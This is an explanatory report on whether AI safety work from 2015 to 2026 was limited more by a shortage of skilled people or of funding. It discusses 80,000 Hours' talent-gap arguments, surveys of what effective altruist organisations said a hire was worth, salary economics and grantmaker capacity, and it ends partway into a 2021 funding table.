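# Talent Constraints and Funding Constraints in AI Safety Grantmaking, 2015 to 2026

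## What it means to be short of people or short of money

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or a loss of human control. Since 2015, its funders and the advisers who steer newcomers towards it have disagreed about what holds it back. Some see a talent constraint, meaning that one more suitable worker would add much more than the money needed to employ them. Others see a funding constraint, meaning that suitable people and good projects exist but lack funding. A funder who thinks people are scarce will pay for courses and fellowships, while one who thinks money is scarce will support researchers already at work and look for other donors.

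The field is small. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Of these, about 600 were in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. They work at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, in university groups and at several dozen nonprofits. McAleese searched for safety organisations and estimated each one's headcount from its website, so the count leaves out people who do safety work under another label. Some of the headcounts were also too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that the group had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese had counted, while someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought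 that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on the relevant risks. The true total is probably higher than 1,100.

Companies and governments pay their own safety staff. Most of the nonprofits depend on philanthropy, and much of that money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of funders that the small grantmaking platform Manifund keeps up to date, gives a 2025 figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving. The other funders with a 2025 figure on the list total less than $160 million, including some double counting. For 2026, Manifund expected about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $250 million from the next largest funder, the OpenAI Foundation. If Coefficient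 Giving moved a tenth of its 2026 money from one kind of work to another, it would shift about $100 million, the most that Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, planned to give that year.

When a funder as large as Coefficient Giving changes its mind about what is scarce, many nonprofits have to change their hiring plans. It gave one grantee, Epoch AI, $8.5 million in general support in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026, according to the donor list on Epoch AI's *Support us* page.

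### Two organisations and a marginal test

The usual illustration comes from Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. It describes two organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has under $1 million, which only just covers its costs, and several able people have asked it for work that it cannot afford to give them. A is more talent constrained because its main limit is a shortage of skilled people, while B is more funding constrained because its main limit is money. Most real organisations fall somewhere between the two.

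80,000 Hours, the career-advice charity that did most to spread the idea of talent constraints, tried to define it more precisely in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). Under its definition, a cause is constrained by a type of talent if adding a paid worker of that type would create much more progress than adding funding equal to the worker's salary. The definition concerns marginal value, or what the next worker or dollar would add, so a field may have no use for another worker even if its average worker is very productive.

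Suppose one more worker adds *g* units of progress a year and one more dollar adds *m*. The ratio *R* = *g*/*m* is the most money the organisation would give up to hire that worker, or to keep one it already has. Under this test, a talent constraint means that *R* is far above *w*, the yearly cost of employing the worker. 80,000 Hours also states the test in terms of elasticities, the percentage rise in output from a one per cent rise in an input. When the money is the wage bill for the same workers, the elasticity for workers divided by the elasticity for money equals *R*/*w*, so the two versions agree.

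Organisation B has applicants waiting, so a sum equal to one salary buys exactly one more worker, and *R* equals *w*. At Organisation A, another $100,000 would sit in the bank, so *m* is close to zero and *R* is very large. But *R* can be large because the missing worker would be excellent or because the organisation already has more money than it can use, and *R* alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. An *R* close to *w* doesn't prove a funding constraint either, because *R* would also be close to *w* at an organisation where another worker and another salary's worth of money would both achieve very little.

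One way to estimate *R* is by survey. 80,000 Hours asked four biomedical professors how much money a year they would give up to have one unusually good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000 and two were in the millions, a range consistent with anything from a mild shortage to a desperate one. Later surveys asked effective altruist organisations similar questions, usually about a recent hire. *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, a follow-up by 80,000 Hours meant to clear up confusion about the term, cautioned that what an employer would pay to keep someone overstates the case for recruiting, because finding a new hire takes a costly, slow and risky search, while the existing employee is already there.

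The follow-up gives a second definition, which compares careers. An organisation is talent constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically help it more by taking the job than by earning to give, that is, by taking a well-paid job elsewhere and donating much of the income. This definition is useful to a person choosing a career, but 80,000 Hours itself points out a flaw in using it to measure scarcity. A charity that needs a chief operating officer would look less constrained than one that needs a community organiser, even if both hires added the same value, because good operating officers could earn and donate more.

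### Both, neither, and which role

An organisation can be short of both people and money, or of neither, although more money tends to make hiring the tighter limit and more hiring tends to use up money. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a project with a simple model that it could repeat at scale with little management, but only by employing many expensive people with a rare skill that is hard to test for. Such a project would gain a lot from another donor or another recruit. Several organisations in the charity's 2018 survey reported neither constraint. An employer in that position may lack managers or may not yet know what its next project should be, and neither a donation nor a clever graduate would fix that quickly.

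The answer also depends on the role. Employers usually need someone with an unusual combination of skills, though the word "talent" suggests that any able person will do. For AI, 80,000 Hours listed machine-learning researchers capable of field-defining work who also understood the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), people who could run the operations of a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff, and policy experts able to work in influential government posts. One employer might have a hundred good applicants for a junior research post and none for the post of supervisor, so its *R* would be near the salary for the junior post and many times the salary for the supervisor. Saying that "the field" is short of people averages over these cases and can mislead people who read it as advice. Similarly, the effective altruism wiki's entry *Constraints on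 effective altruism* now adds entrepreneurship, vetting and risk tolerance to the list of scarce resources, and reports a later view that "specific skills and capacity" are the real bottleneck.

A funder can change the balance, which complicates the test. Suppose it can spend on direct work, meaning research and policy projects, or on field-building, meaning courses, fellowships, career advice and anything else that enlarges the field. If a dollar of field-building achieves more, the funder should move money there. As it does, the gap in returns narrows, because each further recruit costs more than the last and the funder cuts the weakest direct projects first. A funder spending optimally would stop when the last dollar did about as much good in either area.

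If finding and training one more suitable worker costs *c* a year, spread over the time that person stays in the field, the funder should expand field-building until *R* = *w* + *c*. At that point a worker is still worth *c* more than the salary. So when a hire is worth far more than the salary, the reason may be only that such people are expensive to find and train, not that funders have neglected training. Arguing for more training therefore also requires an estimate of *c*, which could be very large for senior researchers.

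In practice, funders will miss this balance, sometimes for years, because money can arrive much faster than skills. 80,000 Hours attributes the shortage it described to large funders entering its favoured causes from 2014, which sharply increased demand for certain key positions while the number of people able to fill them could not rise as fast.

### Why not just pay more?

Organisation A has $500,000 a year for each member of staff. If it has gone twelve months without finding anyone, why has it not doubled the salary on offer? Vipul Naik raised this objection against employers who said they would turn down large donations in exchange for an outstanding hire. An employer who values a person that highly could offer them some of the money. Effective Altruism Concepts cites Naik for the suggestion that "talent-constrained" organisations might simply not be paying enough, in which case much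 of the apparent shortage of people results from decisions about pay.

*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, an essay on hiring in effective altruism ("EA"), defines an organisation as talent constrained only if it lacks the people it needs and cannot hire them reasonably easily "despite offering competitive compensation". In the essay's flow chart, an employer whose pay already matches the for-profit sector has a recruiting problem and should spend more on recruiting. If it cannot afford to, it has a funding problem. The essay concludes that funding gaps often cause talent gaps.

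This definition is easier to apply than the marginal one, since anyone can look up salaries, but it gives odd results in AI. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* explains that AI companies bid so high for a few people because a researcher who can add something that several ordinary researchers cannot is worth a great deal, and a race between companies pushes pay up further. It mentions alleged packages of $100 million from Meta, which no charity can match. Because the definition requires competitive pay, a shortage of the researchers these companies want most would almost never count as a talent constraint, however few there were.

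Employers have given several replies to Naik's question, and they are not equally good.

The best-known argument for low pay is mission fit. One respondent to a 2017 survey of effective altruist leaders argued that higher salaries would do little to attract top talent, since the most suitable candidates are also the most altruistic. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* counters that willingness to work for low pay is a poor guide to altruism and to fit for the job. Experienced candidates are more likely to have children and mortgages, and may have to give up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, so low pay selects for youth at least as much as for commitment. A contributor to the discussion of *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations* adds that recruiters who care about a trait, such as a willingness to overcome motivated reasoning, should look for it directly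 rather than infer it from the salary a candidate will accept. Mission fit is therefore a weak reason to pay people little, though it is a good reason to screen applicants carefully.

A better reply is that new staff, especially junior staff, need supervision from someone who already knows the work, and paying recruits more does not give that person more time. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2026), describes this problem at Coefficient Giving in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Its AI teams have hired people straight out of university who soon did well, but they can take on only so many before they need more experienced managers. This reply shifts the shortage to managers, though, and Naik's question can be asked about them too.

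80,000 Hours argued in 2015 that AI safety skills took many years to acquire and that few people were interested, so "even raising salaries won't help significantly". This is convincing over a horizon of two or three years but much less so over ten, because students notice what a field pays when they decide what to study.

The remaining reply concerns pay norms. About a third of respondents to the 2017 survey worried that a high salary for a new hire would force them to raise everyone else's to avoid resentment. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an employer with ten equally paid staff. If it has to raise everyone's pay by 10 per cent to attract one more person, that person effectively costs double the old average salary. This is the strongest of the replies because it explains how an employer could badly want another worker, have money in the bank, and still be right not to raise its offer.

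### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an employer pays ten staff $150,000 a year each. It values one more hire at $1 million a year, and the only suitable candidate won't accept less than $200,000. If only the new hire gets the higher salary, the employer pays $200,000 for work it values at $1 million, so it should make the hire.

Now suppose everyone's pay has to rise to match. With ten staff, raises of $50,000 each cost $500,000 a year. Adding the new salary brings the cost of the hire to $700,000, which is $300,000 less than it is worth. With twenty staff, the raises cost $1 million and the hire costs $1.2 million, $200,000 more than it is worth. The break-even point is sixteen staff.

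| Existing staff | Raises for existing staff | Salary of new hire | Full cost per year | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 | +$300,000 |
| 16 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 20 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,200,000 | −$200,000 |

The employer with twenty staff values the candidate at five times the salary but is right not to hire them. In a survey, it will truthfully say that it would give up a large sum for another good person at its current pay rates. Economists call this monopsony. The employer has to raise its wage to attract more workers, and existing staff get the raise too, so each extra worker costs more than their own wage.

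This result depends partly on the employer hiring only one person. The raises cost the same however many people join, so if a second candidate of equal value would also come for $200,000, the employer with twenty staff would pay $1.4 million for $2 million of value and should hire both. A new organisation with no existing staff can start on the higher scale and avoid the raises. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from the raises, such as keeping experienced people who would otherwise have left. Pay norms are therefore a better explanation for why one established employer might leave one post empty than for a shortage across a whole field over many years.

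### What each diagnosis recommends

A shortage of people and a shortage of money call for different spending, and addressing the wrong one can make things worse. If a field can't afford to hire the graduates of its training programmes, those programmes produce more applicants for Organisation B to turn away.

| Diagnosis | What one would expect to see | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few people have the skill | Posts stay empty even at high pay | Training programmes | Graduates find no supervisor, or no salary |
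| Suitable people work elsewhere | Candidates decline offers over pay | Higher pay | Raises for existing staff cost more than the hire adds |
| Money is short, or comes from too few sources | Good projects fail for lack of funds, or depend on a single donor | More donors | New donors prefer other kinds of work |
| Funders lack staff to assess and create grants | Money goes unspent while proposals queue | More grantmakers | Recruits come from the same small pool as researchers and founders |
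| Funders have money and staff but turn down useful projects | Projects fall just short after review | Lower funding bar | Money goes to weak or harmful projects |

The funding bar in the last row is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. Outsiders cannot easily tell a high bar from a shortage of money or staff, because in each case the applicant gets no grant. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, a writer who has assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that could use another $10 million and asked how that fitted with a shortage of grantmakers. Muehlhauser replied that a good group can lack money for several reasons. It may want donors other than Coefficient Giving, in which case more staff at Coefficient Giving will not help. Its next project may be worth doing but still fall below the bar. Or it may have found a use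 for more money only after its last grant, or be in a queue waiting for someone to have time to assess it, in which case more grantmakers would help.

Caution about relying on one donor is only part of the reason for wanting others. Coefficient Giving itself argues that money is less interchangeable in policy work than in, say, delivering services, because a group's backers affect how others receive it. A right-of-centre group benefits from having recognisably right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European policy from having recognisably European ones, so such a group can be short of money even when its largest potential donor has plenty.

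Hiring more grantmakers and lowering the funding bar are partly substitutes. A funder can also investigate grants less thoroughly, which is easily confused with lowering the bar. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post asked why Coefficient Giving didn't do this instead of hiring more investigators. Lighter checks save staff time and let through more mistakes, but the funder can still reject projects it expects to achieve little. Lowering the bar means knowingly spending money on less valuable work. That makes sense when the money would otherwise sit idle and buy something worse later, so the case for it depends largely on a forecast of how valuable future grants will be.

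## 2015 to 2019: the talent-gap claim and the job seekers who disputed it

Benjamin Todd made the case for talent gaps on the 80,000 Hours website on 27 November 2015. His readers mostly thought of doing good as giving money away. Effective altruism had grown out of the question of how to spend a donation well. Its most successful organisation was GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and its most distinctive career advice was earning to give. Todd thought this history had misled people into focusing on places that needed money and overlooking work that needed someone to do it.

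His best example was a recent estimate that 50 to 80 per cent of the movement should earn to give. The estimate was based on the Against Malaria Foundation, which a couple of people could run but which could use millions of dollars. Todd pointed out that GiveWell recommends the foundation because it needs money much more than staff. An estimate based on GiveWell itself, or on the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied risks from AI, would suggest that most people should do the work and few should fund it. The same bias can also run the other way. *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) records Todd's remark that 80,000 Hours had partly chosen its favoured problems because they were short of certain kinds of people.

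### Todd's argument

Todd began by claiming that most of the causes the movement supported were already shorter of people than of money. For AI safety research, 80,000 Hours cited recent donations, including $10 million that Elon Musk had given through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, the amount it estimated the remaining high-quality proposals needed. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in Cambridge, had won large academic grants and might not be able to fill all their posts. Todd also knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but thought there were too few good researchers.

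The $1 million is the best evidence here, because Open Philanthropy had billions to give away, looked for more to support, and found only that much. We can't tell from it why the other proposals fell short. Some may have come from weak applicants, and others from able people whose projects Open Philanthropy thought less promising than its alternatives.

Todd also mentioned funders who doubted that anyone could make progress on AI safety. They were waiting for a demonstration that it was possible, and he noted that earlier demonstrations had brought large increases in funding. A few researchers with good results could have provided that evidence, but a large number of trainees probably couldn't have.

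Todd then argued that the imbalance would grow over the next two to five years. Many people earning to give were early in lucrative careers and not yet donating much, so he expected their total giving to rise about tenfold in "the next couple of years". Open Philanthropy, which might eventually give away $8 billion, was granting tens of millions of dollars a year and seemed to be planning for hundreds of millions. Todd estimated that the $8 billion would earn $400 million a year at a 5 per cent return, and that spending the capital over 40 years would add $200 million a year, for a total of $600 million. This overstates the total, because the interest would shrink as the capital was spent, and equal annual payments over 40 years would be about $466 million. Todd saw nothing that would expand the supply of people at a similar rate.

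Todd's forecast that earning to give would grow tenfold in two years looks too high. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a survey from the summer of 2016 of 22 people who were earning to give, including most of the large donors to "meta-charities", which build the effective altruism movement or advise its donors. Together they gave $5.6 million a year and expected this to roughly triple, to $16.3 million a year, in five years' time. Todd had been writing about a wider group, so the survey doesn't test his forecast directly, but its respondents expected much slower growth than he did.

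A year later, 80,000 Hours revised the figures to include new money, such as grants from Open Philanthropy, and put the expected growth in donations at 28 per cent a year. But many of the organisations had been increasing their budgets by more than 50 per cent a year. Open Philanthropy generally wouldn't pay more than half of a group's budget, so the organisations needed other donors to match its grants. 80,000 Hours warned that without new donors they could run short of money within five years. The warning appeared in the same article as the survey results that made "talent gaps" look enormous.

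Todd also gave reasons to think the shortage of people would last. Money can move quickly to a newly discovered gap, but building a trusted team takes years. In a footnote that he called especially uncertain, he added that donors can't easily check difficult research. If a donor pays a computer scientist with no interest in existential risk to study the dangers of AI, the donor will struggle to tell good progress from bad, and the scientist may not know which questions matter. Donors therefore want people who already care about the problem, and offering a salary doesn't create more of them. This is a good explanation of why money might fail to buy research, but it describes a shortage of trust. If it is right, the shortage should be milder wherever outsiders can judge the work, as they can when a charity distributes malaria nets.

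Todd concluded that fewer people should earn to give and more should learn to do the work themselves. He still recommended earning to give for several groups, including people with a real chance of succeeding as technology founders or quantitative traders, and people unsure which cause to support. He also thought it suited people who wanted to devote only part of their resources to helping others, since someone who is 30 per cent altruistic can give away 30 per cent of their income but can't easily do 30 per cent of a job.

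He accepted that some causes were short of money. People who thought no other intervention did much more good than cash transfers to the world's poorest people should regard funding as the main problem, because such transfers could absorb vast sums. The campaign against factory farming also needed money more than people. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators had told him that vegan advocacy charities had plenty of keen volunteers but not enough money to hire them.

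### What the leaders said a hire was worth

Todd suggested testing for a talent gap by asking a cause's leaders how they would trade extra money against extra staff. 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruist organisations this question in 2017 and 2018, mostly at a meeting in Oakland. Thirty-eight people took part in the first survey and 37 in the second, though many skipped questions. 80,000 Hours aimed to include at least one person from every organisation that had full-time staff and founders strongly committed to effective altruism. According to its *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), the second group included four people from Open Philanthropy, three from 80,000 Hours itself, two from the Future of Humanity Institute and one each from OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit.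 One respondent, commenting on 80,000 Hours' announcement of the 2017 results, doubted that the sample represented the movement's leaders well.

The question that drew most attention was about a typical recent hire, senior or junior. In 2018, respondents had to say how much money they would need to receive that day "to make you indifferent about that person having to stop working for you", or for anyone else, for the next three years. In the slightly different 2017 version, they had to imagine that the person had not been available for anyone to hire for a further three years.

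| Stated value of a recent hire over three years | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior, 10th percentile | $500,000 | $380,000 |
| Senior, median | $1 million | $3 million |
| Senior, 90th percentile | $19 million | $20 million |
| Junior, 10th percentile | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Junior, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior, 90th percentile | $1 million | $3.2 million |

Between 23 and 27 people answered each part. 80,000 Hours called the two years' answers very similar, yet the senior median tripled. With so few answers spread over so wide a range, the median could triple because a few people changed their minds or didn't respond.

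Averages make the figures look even larger. In 2017 the mean for a senior hire was $7.6 million, but 80,000 Hours found that excluding one outlier lowered it to $3.6 million. If 24 people answered, that respondent must have valued a senior hire at about $100 million.

The junior medians are much less startling when spread over three years, at about $83,000 a year for 2017 and $150,000 a year for 2018. If respondents had subtracted salary, these figures are what a junior hire was worth above their pay, or *R* − *w* in the earlier notation. An organisation that had to spend that much on finding and training each recruit would be right to hire slowly. The senior median for 2018 comes to $1 million a year, which is harder to explain by hiring and training costs.

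Few of these answers concerned AI researchers. Typical senior roles were director of operations, director of research and chief executive, and typical junior roles included research assistant, events organiser and web developer. In a separate 2018 question, respondents estimated how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add to the community someone who could get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. The median for an AI strategy researcher was $1.43 million.

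This question is closer to what a funder of training programmes wants to know, because it concerns a new person. But respondents had to guess what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Those who pictured cuts to that year's grants would probably give a lower figure than those who pictured forgoing a health grant thirty years later. The middle 80 per cent of answers for a technical researcher ranged from $350,000 to $8.2 million.

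The 2017 survey also included a question closer to 80,000 Hours' own definition, which compares the elasticities of output with respect to workers and money. Eighteen respondents estimated how much more good they would do over three years with twice the funding, and then with twice as many applicants of the same quality. The medians were 28 per cent and 40 per cent. Doubling the applicants was worth about 1.4 times as much as doubling the money, but the definition requires the figure for talent to be much higher than the figure for money. The test is inexact, since twice the applicants would not mean twice the staff. Even so, the result suggests that the organisations wanted more of both, with some preference for people, and it doesn't fit easily with the claim that one colleague was worth millions of dollars.

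### A past hire and the next applicant

80,000 Hours came to think that the question about recent hires had misled people, and its *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives several reasons. Most respondents had answered after a couple of minutes' thought. They could easily picture losing a colleague, but not how they would adapt or what they would do with the money. Some organisations could raise funds whenever they wanted, so another donation meant little to them and any employee looked valuable by comparison.

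The most important mistake was to treat the value of a past hire as the value of the next one. 80,000 Hours gives an invented example with three candidates, each of whom would take up $100,000 worth of a manager's time a year. The best would produce $150,000 of value, the second $110,000 and the third $100,000. Net of the manager's time, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36 per cent more than the runner-up but is worth five times as much to the employer. Such an organisation could lose a lot if its latest recruit left and still be right to turn away good applicants.

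As soon as the second survey came out, readers wondered why organisations turned down people who seemed qualified if a junior employee was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. 80,000 Hours (2018), in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, replied that the organisations surveyed had fewer than 30 staff each and could take on only a few newcomers at a time. Together they had hired about 30 to 50 people over the previous year. New staff needed training and had to earn their colleagues' trust before doing important work alone, and one bad hire could undo the work of several good ones. The person who wrote the survey question said in the discussion that its framing was "probably a mistake".

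One critic concluded from this reply that every hidden burden of hiring is also a reason to prefer earning to give, because a donor doesn't take up a manager's time. 80,000 Hours answered that a donation meant to pay for new staff creates the same burdens, so they cancel out. The critic objected that these organisations were already growing as fast as they felt able to, so they would probably spend extra money on something else, such as higher salaries or grants to other groups.

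The critic was right if the job would otherwise stay empty, because filling it takes managers' time, and a shortage of that time was holding the organisation back. If someone else would take the job, the organisation spends that time anyway, and the applicant should ask how much better they are than the next candidate. The survey did not cover that question.

Another commenter argued that "talent" covered two very different groups. In the commenter's view, organisations would take almost anyone who could run a research group or manage a nonprofit's operations, because such people need little supervision, but junior posts attracted more good candidates than managers could supervise. The commenter worried about a 23-year-old management consultant who hears that effective altruist organisations are desperate for good people, leaves a promising career and spends a miserable period applying for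 job after job.

### Different causes, specific skills

Spartz (2018) had raised an earlier objection in *"EA" doesn't have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps*, arguing that people disagreed because they had different causes in mind. Spartz thought that global poverty work was short of about 10 people and $86 million. Closing the funding gap would take 1,720 people each giving $50,000 a year. Spartz also thought that AI work was short of about 50 people, including researchers and operations staff, but needed very little additional money, since many projects were turning away even large funders.

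Spartz was not very confident in the numbers, particularly the one for AI. A commenter replied that if the whole field had about 50 people, another 50 would be a very large gap. Someone else said that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which worked on AI among other risks, was short of money. Todd agreed that needs differed by cause. He explained that 80,000 Hours typically used "talent constrained" to mean that direct work generally beat earning to give in the causes it favoured. This can be true even when there are many more applicants than jobs.

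By then Todd's example of factory farming was out of date. Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal grants, had said in September 2017 that animal groups had been short of money until eighteen months or two years earlier. That puts the change between late 2015 and early 2016, about when Todd's article came out. Bollard credited it largely to the arrival of Open Philanthropy and other new donors, and thought a shortage of staff had become the larger problem. He was not a neutral judge, since he was assessing his own programme, and one commenter on Spartz's post blamed the shortage of staff on poor pay, much as Vipul Naik had for "talent-constrained" organisations in general. Still, one new funder could reverse the diagnosis within months, so it was a poor basis for choosing a degree.

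On 12 November 2018, 80,000 Hours published its own correction, an article on nine misconceptions about talent gaps. The organisation accepted part of the blame for the confusion and recommended that people name the particular skills a field lacked. It also argued, contrary to what many readers had inferred, that a severe talent gap is evidence that most people can't easily help, because employers struggle to fill a post when very few people fit it.

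80,000 Hours backed this up with arithmetic. A typical hiring process accepts 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, so even an organisation three times as keen to hire would accept only 3 to 30 per cent and still reject most people who applied. 80,000 Hours suggested that employers publish their ratios of applicants to hires. A reader of the article's forum copy doubted that this would help, because acceptance rates are a poor measure of the skill a job requires. The reader's example was a Walmart in Washington that had accepted about 2.6 per cent of applicants.

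In the correction, 80,000 Hours also pointed out that organisations usually describe what they need over the next year or so, while someone building expertise has to think 5 to 20 years ahead. Some posts that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were now attracting so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell which were best. But 80,000 Hours kept its main advice that people who might fit one of the scarce roles should usually try for it first, and should rarely make earning to give their top priority.

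### A year of applications

The most widely discussed complaint came three months after the correction, in February 2019, when a job seeker published *After one year of applying for EA jobs* under a pseudonym on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. In twelve months the writer had applied for 20 positions, abandoning three of the applications, and received no offers. The applications took seven or eight weeks of full-time work, including 50 hours applying to a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute and 32 hours applying for a job in the office of the philosopher Will MacAskill. The writer was paid for some of that time in four of the 20 applications.

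The writer had heard that the movement badly needed people and that donations were no longer the main problem. After so many rejections, the message seemed to the writer to have become "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you." The writer knew several others with strong academic records who had applied for at least five such jobs and got none.

Such poor odds were normal. 80,000 Hours later put the acceptance rate for any one application at under 10 per cent, with only 20 to 40 openings a year across about 20 organisations. If each of 17 completed applications had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, all of them would fail about 42 per cent of the time. With a 10 per cent chance, the figure would be about 17 per cent. People who had read only the 2015 article or the survey figures would not have known that a strong candidate could easily go a year without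 an offer.

The account is weaker evidence about AI safety, because none of the 20 positions was in technical AI safety research. Most were in operations, grantmaking, biosecurity or general research. People who fail to find a job also have more reason to write about it. In the comments on *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, another applicant described spending at least 101 hours on applications in 2018. Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had rejected this applicant, but a summer research fellowship, an AI safety camp and the same Future of Humanity Institute programme that had rejected the original writer had all offered places.

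One of the original writer's rejections came from Open Philanthropy's search for research analysts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, reported that Open Philanthropy had hired five people. More than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share its mission, and some readers took this to mean that it had all the talent it needed. Todd disagreed. In the 2020 conversation with Koehler and colleagues, he recalled that Open Philanthropy had tried out 12 people for several months and kept five, though it could easily have afforded more. He concluded that it still lacked people who could do the research with little training.

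Open Philanthropy's experience also fits a shortage of managers. Muehlhauser wrote that in most cases it took an in-person trial of about two months to see who would suit the job. An employer that needs two months with each candidate can only try out a few at once, however many good candidates apply. Todd acknowledged that training took a lot of resources and that he didn't know why the other seven had not been hired.

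### Money, people and nobody to connect them

*EA is vetting-constrained*, an anonymous forum post from March 2019, proposed that funders lacked the staff to assess new projects. This would explain why a bottleneck remained even if there were billions of dollars and many able applicants. The writer estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations would gladly hire the people whom established ones were turning away, and personally knew at least five founders in this position.

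The supporting evidence was anecdotal. One new group reached the interview stage with a funder but was then rejected because the funder said it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and relied more on references. Another group approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays, and at one point admitted that it didn't have the capacity to review the application properly. The writer accepted that high standards could explain some of the rejections, but thought it unlikely that every established organisation was a better use of money than every new one.

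Funders gave a mixed response. The manager of a fund for projects that build the effective altruism movement said it had received fewer applications than expected and had time to review more. The fund had accepted about a quarter and confidently rejected about half, and a closer look at the rest had mostly confirmed its first impression. It was short of good projects and of people to mentor them. A year later the manager said this was still true, with about 12 applications in each round.

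A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought *EA is vetting-constrained* was partly right. She said the obvious grants had already been made, and each new one took more work because the case was confusing, the team was inexperienced and needed advice, or the project needed a different focus. She didn't want Open Philanthropy to lower its bar, but thought the movement should prioritise developing more grantmakers and mentors. Another commenter expected extra grantmaking staff to help less than one might think, because they would still have to consult the same few busy experts. A sceptic replied that venture capitalists manage without being leading experts in the businesses they fund.

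These answers make a simple backlog unlikely, at least at the fund that had time to spare. It was also hard for rejected founders to tell a rushed assessment from a negative one. The claim about experienced grantmakers was more convincing because it came from a grantmaker, and it came up again on a much larger scale in 2026.

### What was left of the claim

In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a warning to the top of Todd's article. It said that talk of "talent gaps" had caused confusion, that naming specific skills was much more useful, and that the article could mislead anyone who didn't also read the clarifications. 80,000 Hours put the same notice on both surveys. The correction was five months old by then, and anyone who had found the original article in the meantime had seen the general claim without it.

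Todd's talent-gap claim held up best for AI safety research. Spartz had reached much the same conclusion when looking at AI separately, and in 2020 Todd still believed that anyone good enough at technical safety research could usually find a group to pay for it. The unsuccessful applicants had mostly applied for other kinds of work, so their experience did little to contradict this view. But Todd and Spartz were both reporting what they saw from close to the funders, and neither published a count of unfilled posts, so the size of the gap remained a guess.

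The claim that able, committed people of any kind were scarce did not last. Todd told Koehler and colleagues that the movement had gone through a period with plenty of money and too few talented junior people, but that a new graduate without special skills might by then find it a little harder to get a job than in 2016. If so, the general claim was roughly true when he wrote it and wrong within about three years. The evidence that it was ever true is thin, consisting mostly of leaders' impressions. In 2017 one of those leaders had already described the problem as "coming to trust and train people", rather than a lack of people who could eventually do the work.

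Even the corrected claim was hard for job seekers to use. *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, written by a job seeker, argued that knowing AI strategy lacked "disentanglement research" didn't help someone decide what to learn. Such research sorts out which questions a confused new field should ask. Knowing which organisations wanted to hire for it would have helped. Leaders meanwhile continued to describe the shortage in general terms. In a 2019 survey, they rated their organisations' shortage of talent at 3 out of 5 and their shortage of funding at 1 out of 5.

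By 2020 Todd thought the main limits were specialist skills and organisations' capacity to find, assess, train and manage people. Leaders in both the 2017 and 2018 surveys thought it more urgent to help people already involved move into important full-time work than to reach new people, and 80,000 Hours had already reoriented its material to reflect this.

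## 2019 to November 2022: how surplus money became spending on recruitment and training

By about 2019, Benjamin Todd had begun to wonder whether the number of people in effective altruism was catching up with its funding. No donor on the scale of Good Ventures had appeared since his 2015 article, so committed funds were growing slowly while the movement's membership kept rising. Then technology shares and cryptocurrencies rose sharply, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he would donate most of his fortune, became a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (July 2021), Todd concluded that the movement had an even larger "funding overhang" than in 2015, meaning that committed money had grown faster than the people and projects able to use it well.

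The surplus gave funders a reason to pay far more for recruitment and training, including in AI safety. It depended heavily on the valuation of one young company.

### Counting the money and the people

Todd asked readers to treat his article like notes from a podcast, because he had estimated most of the numbers off the top of his head. He started from published estimates of the largest donors' wealth and assumed they would give most of it away.

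| Donor | Committed funds, July 2021 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | $22.5 billion | 90% of Forbes' estimate of Dustin Moskovitz's wealth |
| FTX's founders | $16.5 billion | Mostly Forbes' estimate of Bankman-Fried's wealth |
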